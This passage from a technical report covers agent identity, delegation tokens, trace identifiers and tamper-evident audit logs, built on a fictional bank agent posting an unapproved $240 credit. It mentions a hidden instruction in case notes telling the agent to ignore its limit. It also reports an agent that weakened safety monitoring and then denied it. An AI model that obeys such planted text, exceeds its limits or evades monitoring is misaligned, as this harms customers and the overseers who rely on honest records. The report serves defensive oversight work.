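| Agent | AG-0117 | Never | The owner, purpose and permitted actions |
| Version | 4.1 | When the model, instructions, tools or limits change | Who approved the change, and on what evidence |
| Running copy | 7c21 | Each time a copy starts | Which of several identical copies acted |

The actor claim has room for all three, because the standard lets it contain further information about the actor:

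```json
"act": { "sub": "AG-0117", "version": "4.1", "instance": "7c21" }
```

The names "version" and "instance" are specific to this example. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds no consistent profile for describing actors across different kinds of token, or for classifying an actor as, say, a person or an agent. Two vendors may therefore use different labels for the same fact, and the bank will have to translate between them.

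Putting the version in the token also lets the bank enforce approvals. If the authorization server compares the version with the inventory, it can refuse to issue a token to version 4.2 until Okafor has approved that version. However, if a vendor switches the language model behind its service without changing the software package on the bank's machines, SPIRE would not detect the change and the check would miss it.

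A bank should never reuse an identifier. If it retired AG-0117 and gave the number to a marketing agent, an investigator who looked up the $240 credit two years later might find the wrong owner. One running copy may also work through several lists in an evening, so its identifier can't separate one task from the next, and each task needs a trace identifier as well.

### Systems that accept only one account name

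Many older systems have room for a single account name and can't read a token. It's usually best to give each agent its own account on these systems. If the ledger can't hold the text "AG-0117 for p.nowak", it can at least have an account called ag0117.

Where that is impractical, the bank can put a gateway in front of the system. South describes a gateway that reads an agent's detailed token and exchanges it for the simple key that the older system expects. The ledger would still log "integration-shared", but the gateway would log AG-0117, Nowak, the time and the ledger's reference number for the entry. This works only if every program has to go through the gateway. If the password for the shared account still works directly, an entry with no match in the gateway's log could have come from any person or program that has the password.

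The fallback is a mapping table, which lists the programs that used each account and when:

| System | Account | Used by | From | Until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud check | svc-fraud-01 | AG-0092 | 3 Mar 2026 | 1 Nov 2026 |
| Fraud check | svc-fraud-02 | AG-0092 | 2 Nov 2026 | Still in use |
| Ledger | integration-shared | AG-0117 and three other programs | 2 Nov 2026 | Still in use |
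| Email service | disputes | AG-0117 and the card disputes team | 2 Nov 2026 | Still in use |

The dates matter because accounts are reassigned. Staff should close the old row and add a new one instead of overwriting it, so that the table still shows who was using the account last November. Even a perfect table can't separate users who share an account at the same time. It identifies the fraud checker with certainty, but it only narrows the source of the ledger entry to four programs. If the ledger has a free-text field, the agent can write its identifier and the case number there. This is weaker evidence than a token because any program with the password can write "AG-0117" in that field.

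Some agents work through a screen, clicking buttons as an employee would. South warns that these agents bypass the controls on calls made by programs, and that their actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's. The simplest way to keep such an agent's name in the log is to give it a separate login.

### Services run by another company

Suppose an outside company runs the bank's email service. SPIRE relies on control of the machines where a program runs, as South points out, and the email company cannot see the bank's machines. The two companies can instead agree to accept each other's signed statements. The bank's authorization server signs a statement that AG-0117 is acting for an employee. The email company's server checks the signature and issues its own token, and its email service logs the identifier. NIST's post lists a similar specification, the Identity Assertion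 JWT Authorization Grant, among the emerging standards.

The bank doesn't have to reveal Nowak's name. Jones and colleagues suggest that a token may identify a user by a pseudonym. The email company's log could then read "AG-0117 for employee 5512", and only the bank could look up who employee 5512 is.

Tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data, pose a related problem. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires an agent's software to state which server it wants a token for. The server, which gives access to the tool, must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass on any others. This prevents a tool from reusing the agent's token elsewhere, but the tool needs another credential for any further service it calls. South reported in 2025 that this step often relied on custom code.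 If the tool makes the next call from its own account, the next service might not receive the names of AG-0117 and Nowak.

Longer chains between companies are even harder to handle. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing mechanisms suit a single organisation and a few hand-offs, but don't adequately express or verify authority that agents keep passing on. For now, a bank has to fill the gap by contract, for example by requiring the vendor to log the identifier it receives and to return the vendor's own reference number for each request.

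### Work that continues after the user has gone home

The examples above let the agent work in Nowak's absence by giving her a token that lasts until 20:00. This is simple but risky, because if the bank withdrew her authority at 18:00, the token could keep working for two hours. Any token that the agent has already obtained by exchange has the same weakness. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old tokens and the new one, so a bank that wants such a link may have to build it itself.

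A refresh token is usually better. It lasts longer than an access token, and the agent can use it only at the authorization server, to obtain new access tokens. Jones and colleagues allow servers to issue one when a program must keep working without the user. If each access token lasts a minute, the agent has to keep returning to the server, which can check each time whether Nowak still has authority over disputes. That authority should end if Nowak is suspended or moves to another department, but not when Nowak goes home.

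For a task that lasts weeks, the bank should decide in advance what happens if the principal leaves. The server can refuse to renew the token, so the agent must stop until another employee takes over the request. If the agent continued in the name of someone who had left, it would produce the same kind of misleading log line as impersonation.

An absent user also can't approve anything new in person. South recommends Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the authorization server sends a request to a person's phone while the agent continues other work. The request can include a short description of the action, such as "Credit $240.00 to account ending 8830, case D-20417". The bank then has a record of who approved each action. In the example, the request should go to a team leader on duty, since Nowak is off work and may lack authority over larger credits.

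Agents also tend to accumulate permissions during long tasks. Under MCP's rules, when a server refuses a request because the token lacks a permission, the agent's software should ask for the missing permission together with all those it requested before. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that this preserves the permissions the agent needs for its other operations. However, it works against the principle that permissions should narrow. Each token works at only one server, so the added permissions apply only there, and the authorization server can still refuse to grant them.

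### Cutting off one agent everywhere at once

If the disputes agent starts posting wrong credits, Okafor should be able to stop it in every system with one action. With a shared ledger account she can't, because changing the password would also stop the other three programs. With an identity of the agent's own, the bank can proceed in this order:

1. Disable AG-0117 at the authorization server, so that no copy can obtain or renew a token.
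2. Notify the systems that it uses, so that they reject tokens they would otherwise still accept.
3. Block it at the gateway and close any accounts that it has in older systems.
4. Cancel the work that it has handed to sub-agents.
5. If the bank is retiring the agent, remove its registration and its permissions in every system.

How quickly the first step takes effect depends on how long the tokens last. At four disputes a minute, an agent with a one-minute token could post about four more credits, while one with a one-hour token could finish the list of 40. Systems can avoid the delay by checking each token with the authorization server before accepting it, but this adds a call every time. South also suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of operations; a limit of one would cap the damage at one credit.

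For the second step, the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives organisations a standard way to notify each other of events such as a withdrawn credential, but it helps only where both sides have installed it. South considers revocation a largely unsolved problem when agents can make narrower tokens for one another without contacting a server, because nobody has a full list of the tokens in use. Token exchange is slower, since every hand-off requires a call to the server, but a bank can tell from the server's log which tokens to cancel. The disputes agent would need about 200 exchanges for its 40 cases, or one every three seconds, which is a modest load.

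Disabling an agent may leave it with accounts and permissions that somebody could later switch back on. South recommends deleting the identity through SCIM, the standard many companies use to create and remove employees' accounts. The bank should still keep the inventory entry and the mapping table, or nobody will be able to interpret the old log lines.

### Published standards and drafts

Token exchange is a published standard, but most documents written specifically for agents are still drafts. At the IETF, anyone can post an individual draft, which expires after about six months. A working group may adopt and revise it, and the IETF may then publish the result.

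*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a general guide. It treats an agent as a workload and explains how to apply existing standards to it without defining new protocols. By September, WIMSE, the IETF's group on workload identity, had adopted the work and replaced the draft with its own, according to the IETF's page for the original draft. At a WIMSE meeting in June, Yaron Sheffer had supported adoption but complained that the text felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear how the workload and OAuth standards fit together, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). The criticism matters because a bank that follows both sets of standards has to decide where each applies.

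*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes how to carry the user's identity, the software's identity and the permission through a whole chain of calls inside one organisation. It is an OAuth working group draft and had reached its eighth revision by March. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft, extends the idea. The published standard changes the outer "act" claim at each exchange to show the current actor, whereas Raut's draft keeps the claim's original value and records the changes in another claim. A fraud checker's token might therefore show AG-0092 in "act" under one scheme and AG-0117 under the other. A bank that mixed the two would need to record which scheme produced each entry.

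There are many competing proposals. According to IETF (2026) minutes of an OAuth meeting in June, a participant had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. The participant had used the AI model Claude to find and sort the drafts, so the count depends on what Claude classed as relevant.

MCP's authorization rules are a published specification, but following them is optional. They build on OAuth 2.1, which the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* shows was still a draft in March. The rules don't require an actor claim, so a bank can follow them fully and still have logs without the agent's name. An extension for companies, which the Model Context Protocol project now describes as stable, lets an organisation control access to MCP servers centrally through its own login system. That should make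 it easier to revoke an agent's access.

NIST has not yet issued guidance on agent identity. Its February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments and plans a demonstration project, but the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project description as a future step. The project's first phase will focus on agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

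| Document or technology | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OAuth token exchange, with the actor claim | Published IETF standard, 2020 |
| SPIFFE | Published open specification, outside the IETF |
| MCP authorization | Published project specification, July 2026; optional |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF working group draft |
| Transaction tokens | IETF working group draft |
| Guide to agent authentication and authorization | IETF working group draft, adopted from an individual one |
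| Actor chains, actor profile, transaction tokens for agents, delegation between companies | Individual drafts |
| OpenID Foundation paper on agent identity | White paper, October 2025; not a standard |
| NIST project on agent identity | Concept paper and summary of comments; no guidance yet |

A bank that starts now can build on token exchange and SPIFFE without waiting for the drafts. It should keep its own claim names, such as "version" and "instance", in one shared definition, so that it can easily change them if a standard uses different names.

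### Can a bank manage so many identities?

One objection to giving every agent its own identity is that a bank will soon have more identities than anyone can manage. Suppose it has 300 agents, each with three running copies that restart with new identities every working day. Over a year of 250 working days, that makes 225,000 identities for running copies alone. Nobody can review a list that long, and attackers can use forgotten identities that still have permissions.

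People need to manage only the 300 inventory entries. Software issues the identities of running copies, which expire automatically. A sub-agent started mid-task needs its own inventory entry only if it has a different purpose, owner or set of permissions. Otherwise, it can run under its parent's entry with a temporary identity and fewer rights. Shared accounts leave the number of agents unchanged and make it harder to count them or to remove one without breaking the others.

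A stronger version of the objection is that identity systems may be incompatible. South warns that vendors are developing their own systems for identifying agents, and that these have limited ability to work together, so one agent might need dozens of identities. AG-0117 could then have one name at the cloud provider, another in the email service and a third in the customer-records system. A mapping table can connect these names, but somebody has to maintain it, and errors in it can send investigators to the wrong agent. Banks can limit the problem by asking vendors to accept the bank's identifier instead of creating their own.

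Cost is also a fair objection. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes that complying with security standards is a greater burden for smaller firms. A community bank with three agents may have nobody who can run SPIRE. It could start by giving each agent a separate account in the ledger and the customer-records system, keeping a dated mapping table, and forbidding agents to use employees' logins. Those measures would have put the agent's name on two of the four lines for the $240 credit, including the one that recorded the money.

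## Choosing what to record and joining the records

Once AG-0117 has its own identity, its name can appear on every log line, but an investigator would still not know what the agent had read, whether anyone approved the credit, or which lines belong to the same dispute. The bank therefore has to decide which facts to record about every event, and to give all events in a task a common identifier.

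### A minimum event record

Eleven fields are enough for most actions. The table fills them in for the $240 credit, on the assumption that nobody approved it. (The ledger reference, revision number and event numbers are fictional.)

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the $240 credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | When did it happen? | 10 Nov 2026, 23:36:16 UTC (18:36:16 local time) |
| Agent and version | Which agent acted, and which version of it? | AG-0117, version 4.1, running copy 7c21 |
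| Principal | For whom did it act? | p.nowak |
| Permission used | Under what permission? | credits:post, from a token valid until 18:37:15 local time |
| Tool | What did it use? | Ledger: post provisional credit |
| Target | Whose account or record did it change? | Account ending 8830 |
| Inputs | On what information did it act? | $240.00; case D-20417, revision 3; fraud result from event e3 |
| Result | With what effect? | Posted as ledger entry L-77310 |
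| Approval | Did a person allow this particular action? | Required above $200; none received |
| Trace identifier | Which task does the event belong to? | 5f3a9c07be1d42e8a6b0c4d9127e8f35 |
| Parent event | Which event led to it? | e1, the start of work on the case |

Each event also needs a number of its own, so that other events can refer to it. This one is e5.

The events have no field for the person who answers for the action. An investigator can look up AG-0117 in the inventory and find that Maria Okafor owned it on 10 November, so copying her name into every event would add little. The lookup works only if the bank keeps old inventory entries with their dates.

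The approval field needs at least four possible values: not required, given (and by whom), refused, and required but missing. If the bank left the field blank whenever there was no approval, a reader couldn't tell a small credit that needed none from a large one issued without the approval it required. Approvals also tend to happen in a different system from the action, such as an app on a team leader's phone. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a blog post from a company that sells login software, recommends attaching a stable identifier to the approval request and keeping it through to the action, so that an investigator can match the two.

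The inputs field is the hardest to fill well. A case number isn't enough, because the file may change later. If the customer-records system keeps old revisions, the bank can record which one the agent read. Otherwise, the bank has to save a copy of the file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. It takes up less space than a copy and can confirm that a saved copy is the right one, but nobody can recover the content from it.

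No single system can supply all eleven fields. The ledger has the time, target and result, and can take the agent, principal and permission from the token. It has no information about the fraud score, so the agent's platform has to record the inputs. The platform is the software that runs the language model and carries out the tool calls the model requests. The language model should not fill in any of the fields, because it might get them wrong.

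The platform should write its entry before it makes a call and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the log will contain an attempt without a result, and an investigator will know to check the ledger.

### How a trace identifier travels

The standard format for trace identifiers comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021). (W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, sets technical standards for the web.) A program that calls another over the web adds a line called "traceparent" to the request:

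```
traceparent: 00-5f3a9c07be1d42e8a6b0c4d9127e8f35-c81e4f02a97b36d5-01
```

The line has four parts. They are the version of the format, the trace identifier, the identifier of the caller's own event, and a flag. For the $240 dispute the process would go like this:

1. When AG-0117 starts on case D-20417, its platform generates a random trace identifier and an identifier for its first event.
2. The platform adds the traceparent line to every call it makes for that case.
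3. The receiving system logs the trace identifier, records the caller's event as the parent, and creates an identifier for its own event.
4. If the receiving system calls another system, it sends the same trace identifier with its own event as the new parent.

When the fraud checker asks the card-history system for recent transactions, only the third part of the line is different:

```
traceparent: 00-5f3a9c07be1d42e8a6b0c4d9127e8f35-3b90d6e15ac7f248-01
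```

An investigator can find every event of the task by searching for the trace identifier, then use the parent identifiers to arrange the events as a tree.

Engineers mostly use traces to find slow or faulty software, and a sample is often enough for that. The flag at the end of the line indicates whether the caller may have recorded data about the request. W3C notes that recording everything takes too many resources on a busy system, and suggests keeping one trace in 100 as an example of a remedy. At that rate, the bank would have a 99% chance of having no trace of the $240 credit. An audit trail should therefore include every event, whatever the flag's value.

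W3C also forbids personal information in the traceparent line, so Nowak's name can't go there. The access token can carry it instead, provided that each system logs both the token and the traceparent line. The token also matters because any program can copy a trace identifier into its own requests, and W3C warns that an attacker could forge matching identifiers to make the data unusable. If an event has the right trace identifier but came from a program with no role in the case, an investigator should treat it as suspicious rather than as part of the task.

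Agents that reach their tools through MCP can send the same values in the message's "_meta" field. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the July specification fixed the names of these values so that traces from different developers' software would match. Without agreed names, an earlier Model Context Protocol proposal explains, one developer might write "traceparent" and another "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent", which would break the link. Even with agreed names, software may not send the values. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software, notes in its documentation that the two ends of an MCP connection produce separate traces by default, so the bank has to check that its own agents pass the values on.

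### What OpenTelemetry adds

Trace Context standardises the identifier but not the description of the event. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats and tools for monitoring software, has conventions for describing the work of agents as spans, its term for timed operations. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, an "invoke_agent" span covers the agent's work as a whole, with a "chat" span beneath it for each call to the language model and an "execute_tool" span for each use of a tool.

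OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded. The model fields could help reveal when a vendor changes models without notice. If a new name appeared in the responses on 10 November, Okafor would have a reason to call the vendor. She would learn nothing from these fields if the vendor kept the old name for the new model.

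The conventions require the version only when it is available, so a monitoring tool can omit it and still comply. They also reflect what engineers want to know, such as how long a call took and how much text the model processed. The bank would have to add its own fields for the principal, permission and approval.

OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry asks developers of existing tools not to change their tools' default version for now. Two tools at the same bank may therefore use different names for the same fact. The bank can avoid most of this problem by converting all events to its own field names on arrival and recording which version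 of the conventions each event used.

### The four lines as one account

If every system had logged the trace identifier on 10 November, a search for it would return the four original lines and two more that an investigator might not have known to look for. The table combines the agent platform's entry for each call with the receiving system's entry, and gives all times in local time.

| Event | Parent | Time | System | What happened |
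| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1 | None | 18:36:06 | Agent's platform | AG-0117 started case D-20417 for p.nowak |
| e2 | e1 | 18:36:07 | Customer records | AG-0117 read case D-20417, revision 3 |
| e3 | e1 | 18:36:11 | Fraud check | AG-0092 scored card ending 4471 for AG-0117: fraud likely |
| e4 | e3 | 18:36:10 | Card history | AG-0092 read the card's recent transactions |
| e5 | e1 | 18:36:16 | Ledger | AG-0117 posted $240.00 to account ending 8830, without approval |
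| e6 | e1 | 18:36:21 | Email service | AG-0117 emailed the customer about the credit |

An investigator could now write a short account. Nowak started AG-0117 on a list of disputes at 17:20 and went home. At 18:36 the agent read case D-20417 on her behalf and asked AG-0092 to check the card. AG-0092 looked up the recent transactions and returned "fraud likely". Five seconds later AG-0117 credited the customer $240, $40 more than it was allowed to post alone, and then sent the email. Okafor answers for the agent, and the financial controller has to explain why the ledger accepted the credit.

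The inputs field shows that the agent had received the fraud score before it posted the credit, but the joined records don't show that it relied on the score. The agent might have posted the credit even without the score.

### When the records don't join

W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) acknowledges that traces often break because a system loses the identifier or starts a new trace. Under the standard, software that receives a request without a traceparent line generates a new trace identifier, so one broken trace becomes two that each look complete, and the break is easy to miss. Some services also restart traces on purpose to stop another company from linking requests.

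If the ledger drops the identifier, the agent's platform can still store the reference the ledger returns, L-77310, which an investigator can use to find the right line. If a system returns no reference, the investigator has to match the customer's details and the times, and should mark the match as inferred because another program could have made the entry.

Clock errors can also make events appear in the wrong order. The five-hour gap on the fraud line is harmless because it only reflects a time zone. But if the ledger's clock ran six seconds slow, the credit would appear at 18:36:10, a second before the fraud score, and the agent would seem to have paid the customer without waiting for the check. The parent identifiers wouldn't show which came first, since the fraud check and the credit are both children of e1.

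The bank should set its clocks from a common source, but it also needs a way to correct timestamp errors afterwards. The agent's platform can log when it sent each request and when the answer arrived, both on its own clock. If it sent the request to the ledger at 18:36:15 and received the answer at 18:36:17, the ledger must have posted the credit between those times. A ledger entry stamped 18:36:10 therefore means the ledger's clock was between five and seven seconds behind the agent's. The inputs field is a further check, because the agent can't have used a fraud result that didn't exist yet.

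A retry can look like a second payment, and sometimes it causes one. Suppose the ledger posts the $240 credit, but the connection fails before the confirmation reaches the agent, so the agent sends the request again. If the ledger treats the second request as new, the customer gets $480. The request numbers may not show whether one credit or two were intended, because software that loses a response this way must repeat the request under a new number, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026).

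The remedy is an idempotency key, a value that the agent's platform creates once for each intended action and sends with every attempt. When the ledger receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result instead of posting again. The platform should log each attempt separately with the same key, so that the investigator can see two attempts at one credit. A second ledger entry with that key would be a duplicate payment. The platform must create the key because the language model might make up a new one for the second attempt.

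If an older ledger doesn't accept keys, the platform can put the case number in the free-text field and search for an existing credit on that case before it tries again. Matching on amount and time alone is risky because a customer who disputes two hotel nights at $240 each is owed two credits, and the platform could mistake the second for a duplicate of the first.

Batch jobs break the join because they start on a schedule rather than in response to a request. Suppose the email service holds messages in a queue and sends them all at 19:00. No traceparent line reaches the job, so it starts a new trace. Dash0, a vendor of monitoring software, advises putting the trace identifier in the message or job. But the event for a job that sends 40 messages has 40 parents, and the traceparent line has room for only one. The job should have its own trace and record the trace identifiers of all the messages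 it handled. When the job uses a file with fixed columns, the bank can keep a separate list that connects each line of the file to a trace.

Nowak's list of 40 disputes is also a batch. If they all shared one trace, an investigator would have to separate the $240 credit from the other 39 cases by hand. Giving each case its own trace avoids this, and a shared run number links the cases to her request at 17:20.

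### The Agent Auditing Architecture draft

These methods work best inside one bank, which can choose its own field names. An outside email company may use different ones. Kühlewind (2026) told the IETF in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that existing logs, tracing systems and authorization frameworks each capture part of what an agent does, but that there is no common way to correlate the parts across organisations.

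The proposed solution is *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an IETF draft that first appeared in May 2026 and was last revised in September. In it, the user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own part of the task. A shared trace identifier links the records, and an audit store keeps them for auditors. Two optional components make the records stronger evidence. Attestation establishes what software was running when it made a record, and a transparency log makes it hard to deny later that the record existed.

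The draft has four types of record:

| Type | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | What people ask for, approve or refuse | Nowak starts the agent on her list |
| Action | An action that takes effect in another system | The ledger posts $240.00 |
| Delegation | One party gives authority to another | AG-0117 lets AG-0092 read the card's transactions |
| Authorization transition | A permission changes | The bank withdraws Nowak's authority over disputes |

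The last type is worth adopting now because the minimum event record covers it badly. A token shows what permission the agent presented, but a dated series of permission changes would also show whether the bank had withdrawn Nowak's authority at 18:00, half an hour before the agent acted for her.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to standardise the format of these records and how systems pass on the trace identifier, the preceding event, the current actor and the principal. They suggest W3C's Trace Context as a possible basis, with extensions for identity and permission, and propose a common way for auditors to search the records. They list all of this as possible work, and the field names in their examples are placeholders. Their sample action record includes the agent, principal and permission, but not the agent's version or the result. They acknowledge that the architecture can't deal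 with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude.

The draft is an individual submission with no formal standing. No working group has adopted it, and it expires on 11 March 2027. Supporters requested a session to form a working group, but the IETF declined on 6 July 2026, according to the request's history (Kühlewind). *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a competing logging format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action and its outcome. A bank that copied either format today might have to convert its records later, so it is safer to borrow the ideas but keep its own field names.

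### Prompts and the model's stated reasoning

In one exchange with a language model, the platform sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool and often some reasoning about what to do next. The minimum event record includes none of this, and a bank's monitoring software may not keep it either. According to OpenTelemetry, telemetry leaves out prompts and the details of tool calls by default because they can contain sensitive data.

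A bank should keep the full exchanges for actions that move money, change a customer's record or turn a customer down, because only the exchanges fully record what the model received. Suppose somebody hid a sentence in the notes on case D-20417, telling the agent to ignore its limit. The event record would show that the agent read revision 3 of the case, but an investigator would have to read the exchange to see that the sentence had reached the model. The event record is enough for an agent that only looks up branch opening hours.

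The model's stated reasoning is easy to overrate because it reads like an explanation. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that models' stated reasoning often omits things that influenced their answers, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. Stated reasoning is still worth keeping with the rest of the exchange because it can suggest where to look. For example, if the agent wrote that the customer had no earlier disputes, an investigator can check whether it opened the customer's older cases.

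With saved exchanges, the bank can run a better test. It can give version 4.1 the same exchange 100 times with the result "fraud likely" and 100 times with "fraud unlikely". If the agent posts the credit 97 times in one set and 12 times in the other, the fraud result clearly affects what this version does. This is evidence of how the version tends to behave, but it doesn't prove why the agent acted as it did at 18:36 on 10 November. The bank can run the test only while the vendor still offers the same model.

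To decide how far to trust a record, an investigator should find out which software wrote it. The ledger's entry is evidence that the bank credited $240, because the ledger is where the money moved. The authorization server's log is evidence of the permission and any approval. The platform's copy of an exchange is good evidence of what the model received and requested, though somewhat weaker if the team that built the agent also controls the platform. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly argue that the data an agent records about itself may be useful but can't settle a dispute with an outsider.

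Anything the language model wrote is only the agent's account of what happened. This includes its reasoning, a summary such as "fraud check done", a statement that the team leader approved the credit, and any explanation it later gives an investigator. The email service's copy of the email to the customer proves what the bank told the customer, but a mention of an approval in that email is not evidence that anyone gave one.

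### How much storage this takes

The $240 dispute produces about 25 events. There are eight calls to a language model, five token exchanges, five tool calls, five matching entries in the systems that received those calls, and an entry each for the start and end of the case. At 2 KB per event, that is 50 KB. Suppose a large bank's agents handle 10,000 such cases every day of the year, and that each exchange with a model takes 40 KB:

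| What the bank keeps | Per case | Per day | Over seven years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events | 25 × 2 KB = 50 KB | 500 MB | About 1.3 TB |
| Model exchanges | 8 × 40 KB = 320 KB | 3.2 GB | About 8.2 TB |
| Both | 370 KB | 3.7 GB | About 9.5 TB |

A single modern hard drive can hold all of it. Backup copies and search indexes might make the total several times larger, but storage would still be a small expense for a bank of that size. Nowak's 40 cases a day add up to less than 40 GB over seven years.

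The exchanges take up more than six times as much space as the events, much of it because the platform sends the same instructions and tool descriptions with every call. The bank could store that text once for each version of the agent and refer to it by its hash. If 30 of the 40 KB were the same every time, the exchanges would shrink to about 2 TB. The stronger reason to be selective about exchanges is that they include whatever customers wrote about their disputes, while the events consist mostly of identifiers. The bank has to protect every copy of the exchanges for as long as it keeps them.

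## Keeping the records intact, private and readable

The joined records of the $240 credit are awkward for several people, because they show that AG-0117 exceeded its limit and that the ledger let it. Somebody with access to them might prefer a version in which a team leader had approved the credit. The bank has to plan for several ways of losing the true version:

| Who | What might happen to the ledger event | Main protection |
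| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider who breaks in | Deletes the evening's events to hide a theft | A copy on a separate system with separate logins |
| An administrator of the log store | Changes "none received" to "approved" | Hashes lodged with somebody else |
| A vendor | Alters records that make its product look bad, or deletes them when the contract ends | A copy that the bank receives every day |
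| The agent | Overwrites a true entry or adds a false one | No permission to write to the store |
| Nobody in particular | Disappears when staff move the log to new storage | Backups and regular checks |

An agent can damage its own log without malice. If it can write to the folder that holds the log, it might delete old log files to free disk space, or follow a harmful instruction that somebody hid in a customer's case notes.

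### Who should write the events

The system that carries out an action, or a gateway that every request must pass through, should write the event and immediately send it to a store that the agent cannot change. For the $240 credit, the ledger writes the event. The store lets the ledger add events but not edit or delete them, and gives AG-0117 no access. The people who run the agent should not administer the store.

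*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a gateway of this kind. A separate component holds the agent's credentials and must sign every call, so it can record each action when it signs or refuses the call. The component can't observe actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file. The agent's own software may report those, and the record labels them as coming from that software. The bank should use a similar label for facts that only the agent's platform can supply, such as which inputs the language model received.

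In most agent software, the program that runs the agent also writes its log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that program, and a second company's model reached the same conclusion. Some records also had unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When its model requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection. For this and a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked calls the model had made, yet each looked complete.

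### A hash chain on three events

A separate store keeps the agent out, but the store's administrator can still edit the records. The bank can make the store tamper-evident, so that somebody can detect a change afterwards.

In a hash chain, the store calculates each event's hash from the event's content and the previous event's hash. The table shows three events from the dispute, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common method, produces hashes 32 bytes long.

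| Event | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e3 | AG-0092 scored card ending 4471: fraud likely | 52d8 | a41c |
| e5 | AG-0117 posted $240.00; approval required, none received | a41c | 7be2 |
| e6 | AG-0117 emailed the customer | 7be2 | 19f0 |

Suppose an administrator changes e5 to "approved by T. Lindqvist", which changes the hash of its content from 7be2 to d306. If she leaves 7be2 in the last column, it no longer matches the content. If she replaces it with d306, it no longer matches the previous hash stored in e6. To hide the edit, she has to recalculate the hashes in e6 and every later event.

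Someone who controls the whole store can change an event and recompute every later hash, which leaves a valid chain. The newest event is even easier to change because no later event contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Checking the chain alone exposed nine of the edits but missed the one to the final event.

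Schneier and Kelsey's late-1990s paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* combines a hash chain with a secret key that keeps changing. The logging machine uses the key to authenticate one entry, replaces it with the key's own hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over at 19:00 finds only the current key. Because the hash can't be reversed, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys needed to forge an entry from 18:36. A separate, trusted machine has the starting key and can check every entry.

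Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that no method protects entries written after an intruder takes control of the machine, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. They also pointed out that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one could send each entry there as it is created. This is the better choice for most banks, because their servers normally have such a connection.

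### Proving that one event is in the log

A hash chain is cumbersome for an outsider who wants to check a single event. The bank from the storage estimate handles 10,000 cases a day with 25 events each, or 250,000 events a day. To connect the $240 credit to the day's last hash, an auditor would need the hash of every later event's content, about 4 MB for an event in the middle of the day.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The store hashes every event, then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves 125,000 hashes. It pairs those and continues until one hash remains, called the root. For 250,000 events this takes 18 rounds. With four events it takes two:

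```
            root
          /      \
        AB        CD
       /  \      /  \
      A    B    C    D
      e2   e3   e5   e6
```

To prove that e5 is in this tree, the bank gives the auditor e5 and the hashes D and AB. The auditor hashes e5 to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result matches the root, the event is in the tree exactly as the bank presented it. In the full tree the auditor needs one hash from each of the 18 levels, or 576 bytes, and sees nobody else's transactions.

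*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted the tree to logs that keep growing. It estimated that, for a log of 80 million events, a classic hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that the log contained a randomly chosen event, while the paper's prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and the bank in the example averages about three a second.

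A growing log also needs a proof that nobody has changed its earlier entries. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe such a proof for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log's operator supplies a few hashes from which anyone can calculate both the old root and the new one. If both results match the known roots, the new tree contains all the old entries unchanged. For 250,000 events, the proof has at most 19 hashes.

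### Where to lodge the root

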